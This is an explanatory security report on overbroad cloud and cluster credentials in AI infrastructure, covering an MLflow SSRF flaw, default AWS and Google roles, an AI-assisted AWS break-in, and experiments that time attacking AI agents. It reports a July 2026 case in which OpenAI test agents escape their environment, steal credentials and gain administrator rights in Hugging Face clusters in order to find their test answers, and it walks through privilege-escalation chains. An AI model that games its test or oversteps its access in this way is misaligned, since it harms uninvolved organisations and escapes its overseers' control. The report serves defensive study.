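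Operators who installed the new version promptly therefore had a two-week head start, while those who waited for a CVE number, which many companies' scanners and alerts depend on, had only hours. By then, the public post had been available to attackers for more than seven weeks.

The security firm watchTowr, which reported the attacks, wrote that attackers were "exfiltrating cloud credentials and secrets". Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, quotes the full statement, which goes on to mention only attempts recorded by the firm's decoy servers. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), watchTowr's Yordan Ganchev also describes attackers trying to extract credentials. Decoys are good evidence of what attackers want and how quickly they move, but they can't show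 how many real servers lost a credential. CISA's listing doesn't show this either, because the agency counts attempts on decoys as active exploitation.

Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* reports several confirmed thefts, after which intruders started cryptocurrency miners or created new users. It names no victims and gives no evidence of the thefts. It also places the attack in a different part of MLflow than the project's advisory does, which makes its account hard to rely on. Attackers scanned so widely that thefts are likely, but none of these accounts documents one.

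Intrusions into other AI servers are better documented. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, Microsoft, 2026) describes attacks that included credential harvesting and cryptocurrency mining. Some exploited LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many model providers.

### What a stolen role can do

CVE-2026-64849 has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, the same for every affected server. CISA rated its technical impact as only "partial", whereas it rated that of MLflow's default password as "total". Someone who logs in as administrator controls MLflow, while someone who exploits the webhook flaw can only make it send requests. Neither rating can take account of the role that an operator has attached to a particular server. (The score also counts no harm to availability, although the advisory warns that some redirects could send shutdown commands to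 internal services.)

The table compares two roles that Tom might attach to the tracker's machine. Neither lets its holder change files.

| What a thief could do | Role that can read one bucket | Role that can read every bucket and start machines |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files in the models bucket | Yes | Yes |
| Copy backups, invoices and other teams' data | No | Yes, if they are in buckets |
| Find passwords and keys left in files | Only in that bucket | In any bucket |
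| Mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense | No | Yes |
| Leave something running after the credential expires | No | Yes, because the new machines keep running |

If the MLflow tracker has no login, stealing the narrow role may add little to the damage, because a stranger can already download models from the bucket through it. With the broad role, the same flaw exposes data unrelated to MLflow.

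The tracker also has to write to its bucket, so even a well-scoped role would let a thief replace a model. Tom could limit the harm by having AWS keep earlier versions of each file and denying the role permission to delete them.

The best-known theft of this kind happened at the American bank Capital One in 2019. An attacker used SSRF to obtain the credentials of a role attached to a firewall machine, then copied data about roughly 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The role could read hundreds of storage buckets, including customers' credit applications, which there is little need for a firewall to access.

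### Roles that AWS services and Ray set up

Tom may not have chosen such a broad role himself. When he starts a new service, he often accepts the role the setup page creates or suggests. The provider doesn't know which files his jobs will need, and a role that is too narrow causes errors and support requests on the first day.

SageMaker, AWS's service for building and training models, requires an execution role for its notebooks and training jobs. AWS offers a ready-made policy for this role, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, which allows most actions within SageMaker, including starting training jobs on expensive machines. Despite its name, the policy mainly gives access to files in storage buckets with "sagemaker" in their names, though it also lets the holder list the names of all the others. The setup page also offers an option to add access to any bucket in the account, which a data scientist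 in a hurry may well choose.

In May 2025, researchers at Aqua Security reported that default roles for several AWS services, including SageMaker, could read and change every bucket in the account. An intruder in one service could therefore tamper with files that another service would later run. AWS narrowed the default permissions in response. This helps customers who set up a service later, but an existing role can keep its old permissions until its owner reviews it.

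Aqua found the same problem in Ray, the program that divides work among the bakery company's GPU machines. Ray's tool for starting a cluster on AWS created a role with full access to both storage and virtual machines. This role is much like the broad one in the table, but it can also change files. The main machine in a Ray cluster needs access to virtual machines so it can start more of them when work increases, but it rarely needs access to every bucket the company owns. Tom can instead give the tool a role he defines himself.

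### Google's default accounts

Google Cloud attaches a service account to a machine where AWS attaches a role, and programs get the account's temporary credentials from a metadata service in much the same way. When a customer first enables virtual machines in a project, Google creates a default service account. For years Google automatically gave this account the Editor role, which let it view and change most things in the project. A notebook that only had to read one table could therefore delete a database or start new machines.

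Tenable, whose vulnerability scanner checked for MLflow's default password, found in its 2025 report on AI in the cloud that 77% of organisations using Google's Vertex AI notebooks had at least one notebook with the default account and its excessive permissions. The figure doesn't measure the share of notebooks affected, and large organisations are more likely to be counted because they have more notebooks.

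Google no longer gives the account the Editor role automatically in organisations created since 3 May 2024, unless an administrator allows it. Older organisations can turn on the same rule, but it doesn't remove a role that an account already has. Somebody has to find those accounts and work out what the programs using them need before cutting their permissions.

Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, also uses service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and manages so that its own services can act in a customer's project. Customers are less likely to review these accounts because they didn't create them. In November 2024, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that someone with permission to run a training job could include code in it that acted as a service agent. That agent could read and write all the storage buckets in the project. Google fixed the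 specific problems the researchers reported.

In 2026 researchers from the same company found a related weakness in AI agents that customers run on Vertex AI. From inside a deployed agent, they used the metadata service to obtain the credentials of its service agent, which gave read access to every storage bucket in the project. Google explained the accounts more clearly in its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own service account for each agent. This advice is sound, but it relies on customers knowing that the default account's access is too broad and replacing the account themselves.

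### The user behind a Bedrock API key

Since July 2025, AWS has offered API keys for Bedrock, which are easier to use than ordinary AWS credentials because a program can send them as a single piece of text. When a customer creates a long-term key on the Bedrock page, AWS also creates an IAM user whose name starts with "BedrockAPIKey" and gives it a ready-made policy, AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess.

The policy is far narrower than the Editor role because it doesn't let the holder open storage buckets or start virtual machines. But it does let the holder run models, including expensive ones, which is all a thief needs to resell access. Tom could replace it with a policy that allows only the model his program uses.

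Deleting the API key leaves the user and its permissions in the account, and anyone who can manage users could later give that user an ordinary access key. If Ines creates five long-term keys to try out Bedrock and then deletes them, she may leave five forgotten users, though their names make them easy to find.

A customer can set an expiry date for a long-term key or let it run indefinitely. AWS recommends these keys only for trying out the service. For regular use, it offers short-term keys that last up to twelve hours and have the permissions of the identity that created them. A program on a machine with a role can create a short-term key from the role's temporary credential, so the machine does not need to store a long-term key.

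### What session-based requests stop

In 2019, a few months after the Capital One theft became public, AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service, IMDSv2. A program must first request a session token, using a type of web request that links and redirects don't normally produce. It must then include the token in a header, an extra line of information, when it requests the credential. Google and Microsoft instead require a special header on every request to their services.

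According to MLflow's advisory, the webhook flaw didn't let attackers choose the headers or send the type of request that AWS requires for a token. It probably put credentials at risk mainly on AWS machines that still accepted the older, plain request. Attackers may have tried all three clouds, as Rescana states, but their attempts on Google's and Microsoft's services should have failed.

Tom therefore has to turn off the old version when he enables IMDSv2, because a machine that accepts both is still open to the old attack. The monitoring company Datadog found in 2024 that slightly under half of its customers' AWS machines required IMDSv2. AWS has since made it the only option by default on new types of machine, but this doesn't change machines that are already running. Before turning the old version off, Tom should check that none of his older programs still use the plain request, since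 they would lose access to the bucket.

Session-based requests don't stop an intruder who can run code on the machine, because that code can request a token just as MLflow does. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), Wiz's study of LiteLLM, shows how an intruder might get that far. It reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the internet, nearly one in ten of which accepted a default master key or required no login. It also describes a feature that let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server, which an attacker could use to take the credentials of the server's cloud role. On such a server, a default key can give an attacker access to the cloud account even if the account's password is strong.

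### Blocked traffic and separate roles

A tracker rarely needs to contact arbitrary websites. If Tom allows it to connect only to the storage bucket, its database and a few named services, MLflow can't reach an attacker's website, so it never receives the redirect. This would have stopped the most reliable form of the August attack, even on an old version of MLflow.

Blocking outbound connections with security groups, the usual AWS firewall rules, leaves two gaps. Security groups don't filter traffic to the metadata service, so an attacker with another way to send a request from the machine can still reach it. Tom could block the metadata service's address on the machine itself, but MLflow would then be unable to fetch its own credentials. Blocking outbound connections also doesn't prevent a credential from leaving in the reply to an inbound request, which is how the webhook test returned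 it. Tom should therefore also restrict who can connect to the tracker by turning on the login and keeping the server off the public internet.

Separate roles limit the damage when these measures fail. The bakery company's tracker could have one role for the models bucket, and the sales import could have another for the sales folder. A thief who took the tracker's credentials couldn't use them to read the sales figures. Tom could also add a rule that accepts each role's credentials only from the company's cloud network. A thief would have to keep working through the server, which is slower and leaves more traces on it.

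Separate roles work best on separate machines. AWS attaches only one role to a machine at a time, and every program on the machine can normally fetch that role's credentials. If Tom runs the tracker and the import on the same machine to save money, their shared role will need both sets of permissions, unless he isolates the programs and gives each its own credentials. A role with few permissions can still lead to broader access if it can take on a stronger role or attach one to a new machine.

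When Tom discovers a theft, he has to close the flaw first. A stolen credential expires within hours, but an attacker who can still reach the metadata service can fetch another. Upgrading MLflow doesn't cancel credentials that were already stolen. AWS lets him reject all of a role's credentials issued before a chosen time. Programs still entitled to the role can then fetch new ones. He also has to look for machines, users and keys that the thief created in the meantime, because these don't expire with the credential.

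## From a leaked AWS key to administrator in under ten minutes

An attacker can sometimes use a powerful role without stealing its credentials, by changing a program that runs under it. On 28 November 2025 an attacker did this in an AWS account about eight minutes after taking an ordinary user's key. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), written for the security firm Sysdig, reconstructs the attack from the account's audit log but doesn't name the victim.

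### What the leaked key was for

The intruder searched for storage buckets with names typical of AI tools and found some that the victim had left public. The buckets held documents for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant texts and passes them to a language model along with a question. They also held working test credentials for an IAM user.

Brucato and Clark think the victim created this user to automate Bedrock jobs through Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs, called functions, on demand. The user could read and change Lambda functions and had restricted access to Bedrock. It also belonged to a group with ReadOnlyAccess, AWS's ready-made policy for viewing nearly everything in an account. A reviewer might have found the read access too generous, but none of these permissions obviously allowed the user to create administrators or start GPU machines,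 both of which the intruder did within two hours.

### Borrowing a program's role

Each Lambda function runs under a role that lets it use other AWS services, for example to read a bucket. Every role has a list of who may assume it. For a function's role, this list normally contains only the Lambda service, so a person who tries to assume the role directly gets an error. The intruder tried this with two roles, lambda_ec2 and lambda_bedrock, and failed both times.

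That list doesn't restrict who may change the function, however. Anyone who can rewrite a program and run it decides what the program does with its role's permissions, so in practice that person holds the role. The victim had a function named EC2-init whose role had administrator permissions, and the leaked user was allowed to change its code. The chain had three identities:

> **Leaked user** → can change the code of EC2-init, which runs under → **an administrator role** → can create access keys for → **frick**, a user with administrator permissions

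The intruder changed the EC2-init function three times so that it would create an access key for another user and return the key in its reply. They first targeted adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator, and eventually got a key for a user called frick.

The attacker could not have started this chain if the user whose key leaked had lacked UpdateFunctionCode, the AWS permission to change a function's code. The user may have needed that permission for the functions that ran Bedrock jobs, but probably not for EC2-init, whose name suggests that it set up virtual machines. AWS lets customers limit the permission to particular functions, so the victim could have blocked this route and kept its automation. Removing the EC2-init role's ability to create keys for other users would also have blocked it.

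The intruder also tried to take on roles called sysadmin and netadmin. Brucato and Clark describe these attempts as failures in their text but list them as successes at minute six in their timeline. The timeline is probably right, because their total of six roles used in 14 sessions adds up only if the attempts succeeded. Brucato and Clark don't describe what the roles allowed, but the intruder turned to EC2-init two minutes later, which suggests that neither gave full control.

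### Two hours in the account

| Time since the theft of the key | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Changed EC2-init to obtain a key for frick |
| 11 minutes | Created a new administrator, "backdoor-admin" |
| 58 minutes | Made the first of 13 calls to models on Bedrock |
| 1 hour | Created keys for two more existing users |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | Began trying to start GPU machines |
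| 1 hour 51 minutes | Lost access |

Brucato and Clark count 19 AWS identities in the attack, but they count each of the 14 role sessions separately. The intruder used six roles and gained access to five users, one of which the intruder had created. Spreading the work across so many identities made the attack harder to follow, and any of them could have provided a way back in.

The financial damage was probably small. The intruder first tried five times to start one of AWS's most powerful GPU machines, but AWS had none free. They then started a cheaper one at $32.77 an hour (about $23,600 a month). They shut it down after five minutes, at a cost of less than $3, and Sysdig doesn't know why. Before making the 13 Bedrock calls, the intruder checked that the account kept no record of prompts and answers. The calls went to nine models, which looks more like testing than the bulk use that resellers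 of stolen model access depend on.

The data theft was more serious. With administrator access, the intruder collected stored secrets, logs, the source code of Lambda functions and internal files from the victim's buckets. They also left plans there for a function at a public web address that would give Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it, but they lost access before they could deploy it. Another script would have opened a notebook server on a GPU machine to the whole internet, letting the intruder return to the machine even after the victim disabled every stolen AWS key.

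Sysdig doesn't explain who ended the intrusion or how. Disabling the leaked key would have stopped it in the first few minutes, but by minute eleven the intruder had two administrators' keys and no longer needed the leaked one. cloudmagazin (2026) recommends short-lived roles, whose credentials expire after an hour. A credential left in a public bucket would normally have expired before anyone found it, but a fresh one would still have given this intruder several times longer than they needed.

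### How much of the speed came from AI

Brucato and Clark believe that the intruder used a language model throughout the attack, including to make decisions. Their best evidence is a script for the GPU machine that tries to download training code from a GitHub page under Anthropic's name. The page doesn't exist, and language models are known to generate nonexistent addresses like this. The intruder also named one role session "claude-session". The code for EC2-init handled errors thoroughly, had explanatory comments in Serbian, and appeared within minutes.

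Some of the other signs are weaker. The intruder tried to enter AWS accounts unrelated to the victim, including one numbered 123456789012, which Brucato and Clark consider a likely hallucination. AWS uses that number as a placeholder in its documentation, so a careless person or an old script could also have supplied it. A prepared script could also explain how quickly the EC2-init code appeared, because the code, apart from the username "frick", would work in almost any AWS account.

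A language model very probably wrote at least some of the code. It is less clear that a model chose the steps, because an audit log records the actions taken in an account but not how they were chosen.

Speed alone is poor evidence that an attacker used an AI model, because ordinary scripts can be faster. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that, over five days in May 2026, six separate operations stole decoy AWS keys from a server set up to look like AI infrastructure and tried most of them on AWS in under 90 seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by the security blogger hrbrmstr, reports that six machines stole 53 decoy keys over six days and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft. These thieves were only checking whether the keys worked, though. Finding a stronger role in an unfamiliar account takes more judgement,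 and a model can read long lists of users, roles and functions much faster than a person can.

But this route was short, and security specialists had documented it before the attack. According to Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, an AWS spokesperson said the company's services had worked as designed and blamed misconfigured buckets. That explanation obviously suits AWS, and it is accurate but incomplete. The public buckets let the intruder in, and the permissions on EC2-init then let the intruder become administrator. The task might have taken a practised person an hour, and AI probably cut that to minutes. If the user whose key leaked had had no access to EC2-init, the same AI would have had to find another way to gain administrator rights, and there may not have been one.

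### Timing AI agents in test accounts

In experiments, researchers know for certain that an AI agent chose the steps. Tracebit, which sells decoys for catching intruders, ran two large experiments in 2026. It gave agents an AWS identity with few permissions in a controlled environment with exploitable weaknesses. *AI Agents vs. Canaries* presents the first experiment, in which ten models made 951 attempts and took 14 minutes on average to become administrator. The average presumably covers only the runs that got that far. One of the presenters was Brucato, who had by then moved from Sysdig to Tracebit.

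The second experiment, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), tested seven models in runs of up to two hours. The nine objectives involved reading protected data, running code or gaining privileges. With only standard decoys in place, 41 of 71 runs achieved at least one objective within five minutes, and 70 did so by the end. For the six models with complete cost records, each objective cost an average of $1.33 in model use. These times aren't directly comparable with the eight minutes in the Sysdig case, because an agent could achieve an objective without becoming administrator.

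The success rate also excludes runs that the model refused or its provider blocked, so it covers only agents that went ahead with the attack. A criminal would sometimes have to deal with refusals or choose a model that doesn't refuse.

Tracebit also compared 26 models and found that early ones rarely gained privileges, while several newer ones did so routinely. Better AI therefore does matter when an account has weaknesses to find. The published comparisons differ in models and decoys but not in permissions, so they can't show how the same agents would do in an account with narrow roles.

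The standard decoys are fake resources that raise an alarm when touched. In the first experiment, they gave a warning before the first critical action in 95.9% of the runs that Tracebit counts as compromises, typically eight minutes ahead. In the second, Tracebit added nine kinds of trap meant to mislead the agents, such as a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. With all nine in place, no run achieved an objective in the first five minutes, and only 13 of 70 had by the end. Tracebit, which sells this kind of protection, expects future models to learn about the traps, so the advantage may not last.

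Other experiments were even faster. *AWS Security Digest #260* summarises tests in which agents went from a leaked AWS key to downloading stored data in about a minute. The agents listed the account's identities, found credentials for another account in a storage bucket and used them to take on a role with more permissions. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, built a system called Zealot, in which one agent directs three specialists. It attacked a Google Cloud test environment, starting with a forged server request, as in the MLflow attacks, instead of a leaked key. Unit 42 reports that Zealot stole a credential from the metadata service, used it to act as a service account and copied data from a database. According to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, this took two to three minutes.

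### Direct permissions and total reach

A key's direct permissions come from the policies attached to its user and the user's groups. Its total reach also includes everything its holder can do through other identities. To find this reach, an administrator lists every identity the user can take on or control, then does the same for each newly listed identity until there are no new ones.

Starting from the leaked user, the first round adds EC2-init's role. That role could create keys for other users, so the second round adds the user frick, who had full control of the account. A reviewer who read only the leaked user's own policies would have seen permission to edit some small programs.

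Five kinds of permission extend a key's reach most often:

| Permission | What it can add |
|---|---|
| Take on a role | The role's permissions |
| Change a program's code | The permissions of the role the program runs under |
| Assign a role to a program or machine | The permissions of any role the user may assign |
| Create access keys for other users | Those users' permissions |
| Read stored secrets or files | Whatever the passwords and keys in them open |

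The last one is the hardest to trace, because a stored password may open something outside AWS. Alger (2026) reports a later case from Sysdig in which, according to the researchers, an AI agent ran the whole intrusion after the initial break-in. The agent took AWS credentials from a notebook server and used them to get another machine's login key from AWS's secrets store. Through that machine, it reached a database and copied the contents. No AWS policy would have listed the database as something those credentials could open.

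Researchers who measure excess permissions have begun to account for such steps. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), which covers applications built from services such as Lambda, sorts AWS permissions by what a thief could do with them. It classes permissions to assume a role or update a Lambda function as privilege escalation, and permission to fetch a stored secret as credential access. Because the classification is based on permission names, it can't distinguish a function with an administrator role from one that can only write to a log, so somebody has to look up the function's role.

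A key can also gain access without any change to its own policy. Suppose the bakery company's monthly retraining job has a key that can update one small function, which tells Ines when a new model is ready. The function can only send messages, so the permission is harmless. A year later, Tom wants the function to delete old files too, and to save time he gives it a role that can read and delete everything in every bucket. Anyone who steals the retraining key can now do the same by rewriting the function. To prevent this, Tom would have to check who can change a function each time he gives it a stronger role. That is tedious by hand, but some security tools can map these connections.

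A defender can also set limits that apply even to an intruder with administrator rights. Brucato and Clark recommend rules for a whole AWS organisation that allow only approved models and types of machine. The victim's account belonged to an organisation, so such rules would have applied to frick and backdoor-admin too. They could have blocked the GPU machine and any models the company didn't use, but the intruder could still have copied the data.

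## One over-powerful cluster credential at Hugging Face

The intruder in the Sysdig case became administrator of one AWS account. In July 2026, a group of AI agents used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights in several separate Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face. The agents had left a test environment at OpenAI and were looking for the answers to their test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentioned stolen cloud and cluster credentials but did not explain why they were so powerful. The company did so on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reconstructs about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

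### Strangers' files next to the company's passwords

When somebody uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a program called a worker opens and processes it. A configuration file supplied by the uploader specifies which files the worker reads. The worker also had the company's credentials, including AWS keys and a database password, in its environment variables.

The agents exploited two flaws in this arrangement. The first involved HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can point to another file for its contents. The agents' dataset pointed to the worker's environment variables, and the worker returned them as if they were data. Hugging Face checked the web addresses in such configurations, but Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) points out that the check didn't cover files on the worker itself. The second flaw let the agents run their own code on the worker.

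Hugging Face has fixed both flaws, but another flaw could still expose the passwords. A company can guard against this by splitting the job between two programs. The first opens the stranger's file and has no credentials. It passes plain rows of data to the second, which holds the database password and never reads the configuration. This is slower and takes more work to run, but an attacker who takes over the first program won't find a password there.

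### Accounts and administrators in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster is a set of machines, called nodes, that run containers in small groups called pods. Requests to start a program or read a stored password go to the cluster's API server, which checks the caller's identity and permissions.

Programs identify themselves with service accounts. By default, Kubernetes puts a token for a service account into every pod, whether or not the program needs one. Everywan's *136 keys in one object* advises operators to switch this off for programs that open outsiders' files and have no use for the token. (Everywan and Delinea both sell security products and services.)

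Google Cloud's *Manage Distributed Cloud connected users* explains that accounts get permissions through roles. A Role lists permissions within one namespace, a named section of a cluster, while a ClusterRole can cover the whole cluster. A binding gives the role to an account. If the bakery company ran its forecasts on Kubernetes, Tom could bind the retraining job's service account to a role that lets it read one stored password. Deleting the binding would remove that permission.

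Tom could make an account an administrator by binding it to the built-in cluster-admin role, and later undo this by removing the binding. He could also put the account in the system:masters group, which has unrestricted access written into the API server's code. According to a CIS check that Trend Micro reproduces, members keep that access even if somebody deletes every binding that mentions the group. Some companies connect an outside program that approves or refuses requests, but Aqua Security notes that the API server doesn't send it requests from members of system:masters. If a member's credential is a certificate, Kubernetes can't revoke it.

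The group is useful for setting up a new cluster before its permission rules work, and for emergencies. The CIS check advises against using it for anything else.

### From one worker to 136 keys

Most of the damage happened on Saturday 11 July. The table combines Everywan's times with the steps that Delinea describes.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents used | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | The service account token in the worker's pod | A way to talk to the API server |
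| Before 19:53 | The machine's temporary credentials, from the cloud metadata service | The node's identity in the cluster |
| Before 19:53 | The API server's normal way of issuing tokens | 24-hour tokens for a storage driver's service accounts |
| 19:53 | The storage driver's right to create pods | Full control of a node |
| 19:59 | The database password from the worker | An internal database |
| 20:23–21:32 | Control of the node and the new tokens | The cluster's stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
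| 21:23 | A key for the company's private network | Access for the agents' own devices |
| 22:43 | The credential of an internal connector | Administrator rights in other clusters |

After exploiting the two flaws in the worker, the agents rarely needed another flaw. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) argues that what they did next was still privilege escalation, because some of the permissions were far too broad. The storage driver was meant to connect disks to pods, but it could also create pods anywhere in the cluster. No rule stopped it from creating a pod with access to the whole host machine.

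Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped. According to trackr.live, encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but the API server decrypts a secret for any identity with permission to read it.

The agents got all 136 keys by reading one object. They used one of these, a reusable Tailscale key for automated testing machines, to add 181 devices to the private network over the whole campaign. Tailscale, which makes the network software, writes that security teams used to treat such a store of keys as a low-priority problem. It sells a product that keeps credentials away from programs, but it also accepts that it should have been able to prevent the misuse of its key.

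### The connector in the administrator group

The same object contained the credential of an internal connector that brokered access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given the connector one credential for all of them and had put its account in the system:masters group. Hugging Face confirms in its report that it "had wrongly provisioned that broker" and that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere".

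According to Delinea, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second of each other, and they reached most of the clusters that had the same setting. They also got a catalogue from the connector with the address and certificate of every cluster it served. These certificates only let a program check that it has reached the right server, so the agents used the stolen credential to get in.

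Everywan blames "defaults" for the agents' progress after the first break-in. That is fair for the token in the worker's pod and for the metadata service, which pods could reach. The explanation doesn't fit the connector, because somebody at Hugging Face had to choose a shared credential and add its account to the group. Safer defaults might have kept the agents from reaching that credential, but anyone who obtained it another way would have had the same power.

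### The same theft with a credential for each cluster

Everywan reports that Hugging Face's repairs include a separate connector credential for each cluster. In August, Delinea reported that Hugging Face had shut down the connector and was rebuilding it. Neither describes the new credentials' permissions, which matter as much as the number of credentials.

Suppose a company has three clusters, A, B and C, and its connector only needs to look up which services are running in each. A thief steals the connector's credential from cluster A. What the thief can do with it depends on two choices:

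| Connector's credential | In cluster A | In clusters B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, with administrator rights (as at Hugging Face) | Everything | Everything |
| Shared, with narrow rights | See the list of services | See the list of services |
| Separate, with administrator rights | Everything | Nothing |
| Separate, with narrow rights | See the list of services | Nothing |

The safest design would have made little difference to the July intrusion in cluster A, because the agents already controlled machines there and had read the stored secrets. It would have helped in clusters B and C, where the agents would have needed another credential or a new flaw.

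They might have found one. The secrets they read also included the private network key and a key for signing identity tokens, and a better connector would not have made either key less useful. The table assumes that each cluster stores only its own credential. If the company kept all three credentials in one object in cluster A, a thief could steal them together, and only the narrow rights would still protect B and C.

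Separate credentials take more work because somebody has to create one for every new cluster and renew them all, which is probably why companies share credentials between clusters. Limiting a credential's rights also takes more thought at the start than giving it administrator access.

### What the agents reached

Despite that access, the agents took little from customers. According to the report's summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they opened five datasets that seemed to hold challenges and solutions from the agents' test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or apps.

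The agents read the internal database behind the dataset server but changed nothing in it, and network records show no bulk copying. The stolen signing key let them create identity tokens that Hugging Face's services accepted as genuine. Hugging Face saw them use these tokens only to read their own private datasets.

They could also change code in a few internal projects, and they proposed one change to try to reach the system that builds the company's software. Rules on what that system may run blocked the attempt. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the company checked its published packages and container images and found them unaltered.

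Several other limits held. The agents never reached the main production database, which accepts connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. AWS refused 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys. It also refused every attempt to make changes through the node's role. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents made their destructive cloud requests only as simulations. AWS checks permissions in simulations too, so the refusals still show that the permission limits worked. These limits didn't depend on anyone reacting, which mattered because Hugging Face's monitoring had linked the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call.

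The small loss is still a poor measure of what the connector's credential allowed. The agents were looking for test answers, and a thief seeking customers' data or a ransom could have done more harm with the same administrator rights. Most of the detail comes from the victim, but OpenAI's August report, as Everywan paraphrases it, supports the central point that the agents went from one worker to administrator access in several clusters in under thirteen hours.

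### What the repair cost

By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It then replaced every credential its infrastructure used, even in clusters the agents had never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster. Deleting the agents' programs would not have been enough, because the programs had spread to eleven nodes and restarted themselves. Hugging Face has not said how much the repair cost.

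Delinea attributes the scale of the work to the type of credential. When several systems share a long-lived key, the company can't prove where a thief did not use it, so it has to assume the thief used it everywhere. IBM's *Disabling the shared credentials* similarly warns, about one of IBM's own products, that a breach is hard to trace to its source if everyone connects with the same credential. With a separate credential for each cluster, Hugging Face could have ruled out some clusters sooner, though the other stolen keys would still have required a lot of work.

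Replacing the signing key was not enough, because services check a token's signature against a public key and many keep a copy of that key for hours. According to trackr.live, such a service can keep accepting forged tokens until it drops the old key or the tokens expire. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

### Why the mistake went unnoticed

Hugging Face called the grant a provisioning error, which explains how it began but not why it lasted. The setting was years old, according to noze, which gives no source. The likely reasons it lasted have to be inferred from how Kubernetes works.

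The connector caused no errors, so nobody had to look at its permissions. Its membership of system:masters may also have been missing from the cluster's roles and bindings, where a reviewer would look. *When is admin not admin* (2024) describes an administrator certificate that contains the group's name, so someone who reads only the roles and bindings will not see who holds such a certificate. A reviewer who asks the API server what a named account may do can also get the wrong answer if they leave out the account's group.

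Even a complete list for one cluster would show the credential as just another administrator. Somebody had to compare the lists to see that the same credential worked in the other clusters, and different teams may look after different clusters. In a post for Hewlett Packard Enterprise's developer site, Jia describes how permissions drift as several teams edit them, until it is hard to tell what an account can do.

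Like Marek's key, the connector was in use, so a search for idle accounts would probably have missed it. Such a search is still worthwhile, because Microsoft found that 51% of the software identities it observed in production were completely inactive.

The relevant CIS check covers the system:masters group. For each cluster, the reviewer lists every identity in the group, including those in certificates and in any table that matches cloud accounts to groups, and asks why each is there. The list should normally be empty apart from a securely stored emergency credential, so a connector would stand out. Everywan suggests trying a credential from the least important environment on the most important one, a more direct test that would have exposed the sharing.

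The cluster's audit log could have revealed the mistake as well. Kubernetes can record which groups each requester belongs to, so a search for system:masters would have found the connector on its first routine request. On AWS's Kubernetes service, however, this log is off by default, and customers who turn it on must pay to store it.

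## How weak accounts and keys are found

No single search would have found every weak credential in the cases so far. Someone scanning the internet for MLflow servers could have tried the published password, but that scan would not have found Marek's key, which has a random secret and no login page. Defenders therefore scan networks for open tools, search files for secrets, check when each account was last active, and compare each account's permissions with the ones it uses.

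### Scanning for open tools and default logins

A network scanner sends a request to each address in a range and compares the reply with the known features of each product. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA, an index of machines on the internet, for the usual port numbers, page titles and reply headers of 15 AI tools. On 20 April 2025 they counted 320,102 services, including 24,531 Jupyter notebooks. Many of those notebooks may require a token, so the count is a poor estimate of how many a stranger can enter.

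To confirm that a server is open or still accepts its default password, a scanner has to try to get in. Two checks, Tenable's *MLflow Unauthenticated Access* (2024) and Acunetix's *Unrestricted access to MLflow*, report MLflow servers that anyone can use without a login. A default-login test also submits the username and password from the manual. Tenable's check for MLflow's default password looks at the software version instead of trying to log in.

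A successful test is a real login, so the tester needs the owner's permission. Tom can test the bakery company's own servers, but he should get written consent that names the addresses and the hours before testing a machine that a vendor runs. He should try each known default only once, because some products lock an account after several failures.

A scan from outside misses tools on the private network, where an intruder may find them later. It can also miss a tool on an unusual port, or a second login page like the one for Paradox's staff. Password tests won't flag a forgotten account that has a strong password. Results also go out of date quickly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the scanning company Censys found 169% more installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, than nine months earlier.

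### Searching files for secrets

Secret scanners look for text with the shape of a credential. Long-lived AWS keys, for example, have an identifier that starts with "AKIA". For secrets without a distinctive shape, many scanners measure randomness with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum covers each distinct character. A string of eight identical letters scores 0, and a random forty-character AWS secret typically scores about 4.8. Software often labels file versions with forty-digit fingerprints that use only sixteen characters, and these score about 3.7. A random key written in the same characters scores the same, so a scanner that catches such keys will also report the fingerprints. MLflow's old default, "password1234", scores only 3.4, so a scanner set to catch either kind of key could miss it.

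These two tests produce many false positives, or reports of strings that are not secrets. *Argus* (2025) lists the common kinds as readable text, placeholders and strings in the wrong format, and uses language models to filter them out. According to Leon, in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets*, security teams wanted to hear only about keys that still worked, so Truffle Security added a third step. The scanner uses the key to send a harmless request to the service that issued it. For an AWS key, the scanner checks which account the key belongs to, which changes nothing.

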